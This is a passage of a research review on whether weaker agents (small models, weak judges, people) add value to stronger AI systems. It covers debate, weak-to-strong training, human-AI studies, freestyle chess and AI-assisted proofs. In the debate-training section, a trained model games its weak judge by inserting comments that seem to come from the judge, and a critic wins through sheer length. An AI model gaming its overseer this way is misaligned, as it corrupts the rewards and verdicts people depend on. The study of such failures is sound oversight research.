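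The table compares the final workflows with two simpler ways of using the same strong model, GPT-4o mini.

| Task | One answer with reasoning | Five answers combined | Small model's workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with large numbers | 39.5% | 45.0% | 76.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 56.9% | 58.1% | 63.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 36.7% | 39.4% | 45.9% |
| Short programming tasks | 72.4% | 74.2% | 86.8% |

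Workflows designed for GPT-4o mini also helped GPT-4o, raising its score on the school problems from 55.0% to 77.6%.

In the workflows that Nie and colleagues print, the gains came from search and depended on tools that the strong model lacked when it answered alone. On the school problems, the strong model writes five short programs, and the workflow runs them and takes the most common result. The strong model still works out how to solve the problem, but a computer does the arithmetic. On the programming problems, the strong model writes three solutions, and the workflow returns one that passes the available tests.

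Some of the gains also come from generating more responses. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the workflow collects up to 15 answers and has the strong model revise each one, for up to 30 responses in all. It scored 64.8%, compared with 58.0% for a baseline that combined only five answers.

Even so, the small model designed better workflows after training than GPT-4o did without that training. The strong solver can reuse a finished workflow on later problems without the small model.

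### Debates before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, and that the judge can follow the disputed point without being able to solve the whole problem. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single strong model argues for one answer.

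The first experiments had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates of one or two rounds in 2022 did not significantly improve people's accuracy on questions about long texts. A 2023 experiment found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, debates between language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Much of this benefit may have come from the quotations, since results without hidden information were less consistent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants produced no similar gain.

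Consultancy is risky because the judge hears only one side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), language models judged claims about Covid and climate. Their accuracy rose when a consultant argued for the right answer and fell sharply when it argued for the wrong one. Debate helped less but was safer, especially for the weaker judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, and every judge chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments.

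| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The paper's conclusion that debate helps people rests on the rise in their score from 41.3% to 57.6%. But guessing would give 50%, and the people who read debates started well below that, so part of the rise may be a return to an ordinary score. They finished nine points above the consultancy group, but with only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, chance could easily produce that difference.

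### When a weak judge benefits

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on problems with definite answers. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. The last column gives the change in the judge's accuracy compared with consultancy, and comes from *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), an online update by the same researchers.

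| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (visual puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +10.8 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (visual puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +10.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.6 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (programming) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
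| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programming) | 65.2% | 52.0% | +0.6 points (not significant) |

The two pairs with the widest gaps gained the most, so a wide gap doesn't prevent a judge from benefiting. But these pairs had different tasks from the others, and five pairs are too few to establish a trend. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others in which every method of supervision, including debate, worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

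In the five pairs, debate helped when two conditions were both met: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check. When its verdict was correct, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement rather than from rebuttals.

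These gains are in the judge's accuracy, which is closer to augmentation than to synergy. In the three pairs that improved, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so a user could have used the critic's verdict without the judge. In their update, the researchers say that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict. One commenter objected that a critic that can choose its side is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent in a debate.

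A judge can still be useful if the strong models might be dishonest, because their own verdicts would then be unreliable. These experiments don't show how well a judge would do against a critic trying to mislead it.

### Using a weak judge to train a strong model

A judge's verdicts can also serve as rewards in training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. In one setup, the judge saw only the solution. In another, it also saw criticism of the solution from a second player, run by the same model as the solver. A third setup based the rewards on the correct answers instead of a judge.

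| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge solved only 66.7% of the problems itself, so the model it trained became clearly better than the judge. But that larger model started slightly below the judge's level. It had more potential than the judge but was not yet a strong solver in the sense used here.

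The critic's main benefit appeared later in training. Without it, the larger model learned to win the judge's approval for wrong solutions, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge, and its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, but only when the critic had a word limit. An unrestricted critic won almost every time by writing at length.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The larger model then learned to fool the judge sooner, but letting the solver answer the critic almost made up for the loss.

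A judge may help while its verdicts are getting worse. In *Research update: RL on debate games*, Llama 3.1 8B judged solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The solutions still improved, and by more than under consultancy, probably because the judge was still more likely to approve correct solutions than wrong ones, which is enough to reward improvement. This was a single training run, so the result is tentative.

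### Strong students of weak teachers

A weak agent can also teach a strong model by labelling examples for it. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform its teacher, which they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model learned from a GPT-2-level one and recovered a substantial part of the difference between them.

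*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then train a large model on those labels, mistakes included, and another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. The *performance gap recovered* is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of 20 points, or 0.75.

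By the same formula, with the judge counted as its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered about 76% of the gap with a critic and 56% without one. Kenton and colleagues report 45% for the critic, but they measure from the score without a critic, not from the judge's own score.

The measure leaves out how well the strong model would do without the teacher. If the strong model could already score 75% when asked the questions directly, the student in the example would still get a value of 0.75, even though the teacher had added nothing. A high value shows that the weak labels did little harm compared with correct ones, but not that they improved on what the strong model could already do.

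### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative, is right 70% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random. A strong model that recognises 101 reviews as similar can learn the label that most of them have, which is almost certain to be right. But if the teacher misreads every sarcastic review, the student may learn to misread them too. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work that attributes much of the remaining gap to such systematic errors, and proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

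More labels from a weak teacher can make a strong student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows in a simple mathematical model that a student with limited examples cannot copy its teacher exactly, and can outperform the teacher as a result. It also cites large experiments with language models in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually removed this advantage, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

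The student's own abilities also matter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested models that learned from few examples or unreliable rewards. Models whose reasoning steps supported their final answers tended to keep improving, while others quickly memorised the training problems.

Other methods don't copy the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that direct imitation can pull a strong student down to its teacher's level. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead rewards the student according to how training changed the weak model. If training doubled the weak model's chance of writing a certain word at a certain point, the student gets a reward for writing it there, and if training halved the chance, the student gets an equal penalty. A weak model can thus pass on an improvement without passing on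 its lower overall ability, though the method fails if the improvement doesn't apply to the situations the student encounters.

The highest reported recovery comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chat data. AI agents running Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production".

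Whether a student should depart from its teacher's labels depends on what the labels record. One technique from the 2023 work strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, which helps when the teacher is wrong about a fact. But if the labels record what the teacher wants, the same technique could lead the student to override a wish it mistakes for an error. The standard test would not detect this unless its correct labels came from the person whose wishes matter.

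## Experiments that pair people with AI systems

In most experiments that pair people with AI systems, a person sees the AI's answer to a question and then decides the final answer. This arrangement is simpler than debate or training, and the result depends on whether the person can tell when the AI is wrong.

### Who was better alone

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of them tested several arrangements, so the review includes 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

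The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To put the results on one scale, the review uses *Hedges' g*, which is roughly

(average of the combination − average of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores.

If pairs average 69% and the AI alone averages 73%, and scores typically vary by about 10 points, then *g* is −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

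| Baseline for the combination | Comparisons | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 370 | 0.64 |
| The better of human and AI | 370 | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | 249 | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when that was the human | 121 | 0.46 |

Stronger people therefore did better with a weaker AI than alone, but weaker people paired with a stronger AI did worse than the AI alone. Since people nearly always made the final decision, the weaker partner helped when the stronger one was in charge. The review can't show what would happen if a stronger AI decided after hearing from a weaker person, because hardly anyone had tried it.

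Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with tasks from one study that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. On bird pictures, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help.

If people had followed the AI on a random share *t* of the hotel reviews and kept their own answers on the rest, they would have scored 55 + 18*t* percent, which equals their actual score of 69% when *t* is 0.78. That score is what we would expect from people who often deferred to the AI but had no idea when it was wrong. On the bird pictures, people scored above 81%, the most that random deference could have achieved, so they must have had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

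The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose among fixed options, combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a small gain (0.19) that could be due to chance. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor stating its confidence made a significant difference. Results varied so much between experiments that the average does not reliably predict how a combination will do on any particular job.

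### Rare errors

Nature Human Behaviour published the review and released the referees' reports in its *Peer Review Information*. One referee of an early draft objected that average performance is the wrong measure for many important decisions. Hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare, serious mistakes, and in software even an error rate of 0.1% can be crippling.

For example, suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and makes 500 ordinary mistakes and five disastrous ones, each as harmful as 1,000 ordinary mistakes. A person who prevents four of the disasters but adds 200 ordinary mistakes lowers accuracy from about 95% to 93%, yet reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 5,500 ordinary mistakes to 1,700. The final version of the review acknowledges this point and suggests measures that weight errors by the harm they do. But the argument holds only if people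 do catch the disastrous errors, which average accuracy can't show.

The term "augmentation" also came from a referee, who noted that a stronger AI improves a person in the same sense that Google or PowerPoint does.

### Generative AI

The 2024 review mostly covers systems that classify things, rather than ones that write text or make images. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, though there was some reason to expect newer systems to do better.

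But the pattern persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them too recent for the first review. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and there the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments). The margins of error overlap with the first review's, so there is no good evidence that the losses have grown or shrunk.

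AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on a different company's model checked 30 more at each stage and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably contains few tests of the newest models.

Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the theory of dividing work, but the researchers call the finding exploratory, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. People also gained more from AI that was better than they were, as they would if they simply copied its answers.

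### Conversation instead of advice

One recent study, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), did find large gains. It analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They first worked alone and then discussed the questions with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

| | With GPT-4o | With Llama-3.1-8B |
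|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 71% | 39% |
| People alone | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Estimated gain over people alone | 24 points | 16 points |

Adding the gains to the people's average gives about 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama, so both kinds of pair beat their stronger member. The weaker member was the person in one case and the AI in the other. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, which they could not have done by copying its answers.

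However, a conversation gives both the person and the model more chances to solve a problem, because the person has longer to think and can rephrase a question or ask the model to check a step. Some of the gain might therefore disappear if the baseline had an equal budget, such as GPT-4o with a second attempt. The gap between 71% and 55.5% is also fairly small.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and its explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. Overall, the people with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that a perfect selector would have. That target is somewhat generous, because on a two-option question even a random guess is right half the time when the AI is wrong. Still, the contrast suggests that being able to question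 an AI helps people notice its mistakes.

People's skill at working alone also only partly predicted their skill at working with AI, with a correlation of at most 0.64. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had performed better when working with it, but not when working alone.

### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

A person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone, either because the person knows nothing useful that the AI doesn't, or because the person has useful knowledge that the pair doesn't use well. To tell which, researchers need to estimate how well an ideal combination of the two would do.

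*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists judged how likely it was that chest X-rays showed certain conditions. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI saw only the X-ray. The researchers used the combined opinions of five experienced specialists as the right answers.

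Accuracy here means the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher rating than a patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's independent judgement scored 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add even though most were less accurate than the AI.

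Seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' judgements 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The prediction improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. By contrast, seeing the patient's clinical history reduced radiologists' errors by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explained the results. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent. Suppose half of similar patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 70%. If the two estimates were independent evidence, the combined chance would be about 84%. But both estimates are based on the same shadow, so the chance should stay near 70%.

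The radiologists made these mistakes even though they had studied 50 example cases with the AI's predictions and few of them thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to combine the information better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The AI dates from 2019, so the study doesn't measure how much radiologists would add to a current system.

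Language models have also helped doctors diagnose written cases. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), specialists rated lists of possible diagnoses and gave the highest ratings to the model's own lists and to those of clinicians who had used it. However, this result doesn't show that the clinicians added anything to the model.

### Diagnoses combined by rule

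If people combine information badly, a formula can combine it for them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed on an online platform. They asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case, and the physicians did not see the models' answers.

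A diagnosis got one point for first place on a source's list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate the source had been on other cases. Suppose the model's weight is 0.6 and the physician's is 0.5. If the model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and the physician lists only a blood clot, the clot gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and beats pneumonia's 0.6. If the physician instead names a diagnosis that isn't on the model's list, that diagnosis gets 0.5 and comes second. A weaker source can therefore change the top answer when the stronger one ranks the same diagnosis lower on its list, and can otherwise add a possibility.

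The best model left the right diagnosis out of its top five in 34% of cases, and the average physician did so in 49%. But physicians named the right diagnosis in about 30% of the cases the best model missed, so both missed it in about 24% of all cases.

| Source | Right diagnosis missing from the top five |
|---|---|
| One physician | 49% |
| Best model | 34% |
| Both one physician and the best model | about 24% |
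| Five physicians combined by the rule | 22% |
| Both the five physicians and the best model | about 15% |

One physician could thus supply the right diagnosis in about 10% of all cases where the best model lacked it. If the physician's and the model's failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 17%.

A combined list still has only five places, so some of these diagnoses could be left out. Adding one physician still improved every model's results, though the best model gained least. Together, the five physicians did better than any single model, even though each was on average weaker than most of the models. Their correct answers tended to agree, while their wrong answers were spread across thousands of possible conditions.

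Mixed groups also did better than groups made up only of models, so adding physicians helped more than adding further models would have. This is close to the complementarity condition described earlier. A likely reason is that models often made the same mistakes as one another, while physicians tended to make different ones.

Editors had chosen the cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice. Better models would also shrink the gains. If a model missed only 5% of cases and a physician knew the answer to 30% of those, the physician could add at most 1.5 percentage points. The gain would probably be smaller, since the cases the model missed would tend to be hard for physicians too.

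### Testing whether experts know something extra

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a direct test of whether an expert knows something that an algorithm's inputs leave out. The test works even when the expert is less accurate than the algorithm.

If an expert knows nothing useful beyond the information the algorithm receives, then among cases where that information is identical, the expert's predictions should be unrelated to the outcomes. To check this, the researchers pair up cases with identical inputs, toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, and count the errors. They repeat this 1,000 times. If the expert's real predictions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the expert must be using information that the algorithm doesn't receive.

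Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which turns nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted a decision to hospitalise as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and returned within 30 days.

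| Who goes to hospital | Share hospitalised | Correct decisions | Share of patients in danger who were hospitalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctor chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Those with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Those with a score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Those with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were correct less often than any of the three rules, partly because they were willing to hospitalise many people unnecessarily to avoid sending home someone in danger.

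The test nevertheless found that the doctors had useful information that wasn't in the score. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts. In 44 pairs, the doctors had hospitalised one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital. The doctors had chosen the right patient in 42 of these pairs, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. One possible reason is that doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous but aren't part of the score.

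No algorithm limited to those nine facts could have told the patients in each pair apart, however sophisticated it was.

### How much the extra knowledge is worth

Extra knowledge may not improve the result by much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) used the same patients to build a combined forecast. They sorted the patients into seven groups within which a simple algorithm could find no further useful differences, then used the doctors' decisions to adjust the predicted risk within each group.

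On 724 patients held back for testing, the adjustment lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, an improvement of about 5.5%, which is small enough to be due to chance. The adjusted forecast gave some weight to the doctors' judgement, but this did not clearly make the forecast better.

Using the doctors selectively looked more promising. One policy let them decide in only one of the seven groups, where their judgement seemed to add most, and automated the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who didn't need hospital care, it cut the share admitted from 77% to 54%. But it sent home 2.6% of the patients in danger, while the doctors sent home 0.3%. Alur and colleagues warn that this may make the policy unacceptable, because under medical guidelines such rules should catch at least 99% of patients in danger.

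*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) similarly found that human judgement could improve an algorithm's predictions from X-rays for nearly 30% of patients, and that researchers could identify these patients in advance. A hospital could then ask for a human opinion only in those cases.

Zöller and colleagues cite earlier work in which combinations of people and AI also showed promise for forecasting and numerical estimates. A less accurate source deserves weight in forecasting, as in the emergency room, when it has information that the more accurate one lacks.

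This advantage can disappear when the algorithm gets better inputs. If hospitals recorded every patient's blood thinners and gave the algorithm that information, doctors could no longer add it. Radiologists could likewise lose the advantage of having a patient's clinical history, since according to Agarwal and colleagues, their AI lacked it mainly for practical and legal reasons. What a doctor notices while examining a patient may be harder to record.

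## What people have added in chess and mathematics

Doctors can improve on a more accurate algorithm when they have information about the patient that the algorithm lacks. This kind of advantage is rarer in chess and mathematics, because a program can be given the whole position or the full statement of the problem. A weaker partner has to contribute something else, such as an idea, a promising place to search or a better choice between answers. Chess players have been trying to do this for more than twenty years, while mathematicians have only recently begun working with programs that can solve problems they can't.

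### Two amateurs and three computers

In *freestyle* chess, players may use any help they like during a game. The first big freestyle tournament took place online in June 2005. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. Their American ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, which is club level. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated 1,000 points higher. Without help, a player facing an opponent that much stronger can expect to score about 0.3% of the points. In the final, the amateurs beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5.

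Powerful hardware was not enough to win the 2005 PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two specialised chess machines, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated early. Four days before the final result, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet.

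Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who had started this kind of chess, drew a different lesson in an essay five years later. He argued that weak players with a machine and a good process were better than either a strong computer alone or strong players with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for this. The final had three draws and one win, and two equally strong sides that draw half their games each have a 36% chance of winning a four-game match outright. Nobody entered the same three computers without the amateurs, so there was also no baseline for measuring what the amateurs added. But the win probably wasn't pure luck, because ChessBase reported that Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth tournament in the series.

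### Openings, candidate moves and arguments between engines

The winners described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They did three things that their programs didn't do.

The first was to prepare openings. In the only game of the final that wasn't drawn, they played a line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games between programs. Their 16th move came from a correspondence game played a few months earlier. By then they had two minutes more on their clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov had used about six of his 60 minutes. They had also chosen the order of their early moves to suit Dobrov's habits, expecting him to answer the usual move without much thought and a rarer one more carefully.

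They also chose which moves to analyse, usually three or fewer, based on experience or on agreement among the programs. Each person explored different lines on a different computer. In a position with 30 legal moves, analysing only three leaves up to ten times as much time for each, which helps if the best move is among them. The real gain would have been smaller, since chess programs already spend most of their time on the moves that look best.

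Their third job was to choose between programs that disagreed, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each tended to misjudge certain kinds of position. Occasionally they overruled all the programs. On move 23 of the winning game, nearly every program preferred a pawn move, but the pair moved their queen instead, to get Dobrov to misplace his own queen. They won, though the pawn move might have won too.

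The same report also describes how Cramton and Stephen's decisions sometimes hurt their play. In an earlier match, they chose a bad move in a complicated position and were probably losing. In the next game, they argued over a decision and missed the best continuation. They were weak chess players, but they were specialists in openings and in the programs themselves, much like the outsiders who won scientific contests with methods from their own fields.

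### Programs take over the same jobs

Two years later, a computer could compete without this help. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own won the qualifier of the sixth tournament, which had 112 entrants. It came only sixth in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that the winner, Vasik Rajlich, played with his wife Iweta, an international master and an expert on one of the main openings.

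However, Rajlich also wrote Rybka, the leading chess program of the time. Entrants had different hardware and software, so a good result might reflect a better program rather than better human judgement. By the eighth tournament, ChessBase was joking about the "phalanx" of finalists with links to Rybka.

In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen recalls that the human's main task in freestyle chess was to decide which program to trust when they disagreed. Once the best programs became strong enough, it no longer made sense for a person to choose between them. Later, programs with quite different designs made the choice worthwhile again, but now another program makes it. Cowen's example is the team of AlphaZero versions described earlier, and the automatic managers that chose between Maia and Leela are another.

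Opening preparation could also be automated, since Stephen had already left most of the testing to programs. Computer preparation could still go badly wrong in 2004, when Peter Leko refuted at the board a line that Vladimir Kramnik had prepared with a computer for their world championship match. Stronger programs leave fewer such mistakes to find. Knowing an opponent's habits also helps little when the opponent plays whatever a program recommends.

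### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation allows them to use programs. Some players believe people still make a difference at this pace, by finding openings that look harmless until a program analyses them deeply or by planning further ahead than a program searches.

Jon Edwards, who won the world correspondence title in 2022, attributes his success to planning. In a 119-move game against Osipov, he needed to make Osipov advance a pawn one square. This took 38 moves, during which he also had to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule. Edwards thinks no computer would have found the sequence. The game still ended in a draw, so the plan added nothing to his score.

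His results in the final show why such claims are hard to test. He won two games, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent quit the tournament. He drew the rest. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, and the programs alone play well enough to get one, even a brilliant idea seldom changes the result.

Suppose 2% of games have a winner, and a program with human help wins two-thirds of those games against the same program playing alone. Researchers would need about 70 decisive games, or about 3,500 games overall, to have a good chance of distinguishing this from luck. A tournament in which 17 players each play one another once has 136 games, of which about three would have a winner.

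Correspondence chess championships don't compare assisted players with unaided programs, because every player is a human using programs. If all the humans helped equally, the results would look the same as if none of them had helped. Players who only copied a program's moves would also have little reason to admit it. A better test would match assisted players against an unaided program with the same computing power. The games could start from unbalanced positions, each played twice with sides swapped, as tournaments between programs already do to avoid draws.

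The continued popularity of correspondence chess therefore isn't evidence of synergy. People may still add something in a few positions, but nobody has measured it, and the draws suggest it rarely affects the score.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has no draws, since a group either proves a theorem or doesn't. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

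*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a letter in which Alpöge describes the work. Alpöge says he chose the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified "toy" setting. He then guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

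Alpöge gives one example out of tens. The proof uses theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. To study the primes up to a number *X*, Claude proposed chaining √*X* of these lifts, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

According to a passage quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge secretly planned as a student to attempt the problem decades later, and he tried to learn every tool that might be useful for it. He was therefore a highly trained expert, so his case is poor evidence about what a much weaker helper could do.

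It is also unclear how much his guidance mattered. The closest thing to a test came in August 2026, when someone at Anthropic gave Claude a one-line request to work on the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude failed to prove it but made a large advance as a by-product, proving that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, up from 41.6%. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist check the result, and Alpöge was one of the two who did.

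The autumn attempt, which Alpöge guided, succeeded, but this was not a controlled comparison. The timeline in his letter starts on October 6 with an OpenAI result that was not available in August, and the later attempt may have had a better model or much more computing power. Nobody has reported giving Claude the same resources in November without Alpöge's guidance.

### An algorithm nobody had asked for

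In another case, people contributed mainly after the discovery. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents faster methods for two classic problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For *n* numbers, the standard method takes about *n*² steps, and the new one takes about *n* to the power of 1.9992. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the new method lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

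For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves only about 1%, before counting any overhead. The result's importance is theoretical, because researchers had assumed for decades that no such improvement was possible and had based many other results on that assumption.

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic methods that relied on a certain problem being hard. Instead of improving them, the model found a faster way to solve that problem, which also led to the improvements for 3SUM and shortest paths. It wrote 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams joined only later, so this description of the session presumably comes from Anthropic.

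The two researchers had tried similar approaches without success. After Anthropic showed them the algorithm, they simplified, strengthened and extended it. They also turned it into a data structure for quickly answering individual questions about a large table without computing the whole table, and used the data structure to disprove three more conjectures.

| Contribution | Riemann hypothesis | 3SUM and shortest paths |
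|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Alpöge | Claude, while working on an assigned task |
| Approach | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Claude |
| Proof | Mostly Claude | Claude |
| Check | Outside mathematicians running proof checkers | The two researchers, then Claude with a proof checker |
| Improvement | Anthropic staff with Claude | The two researchers, with some help from Claude |

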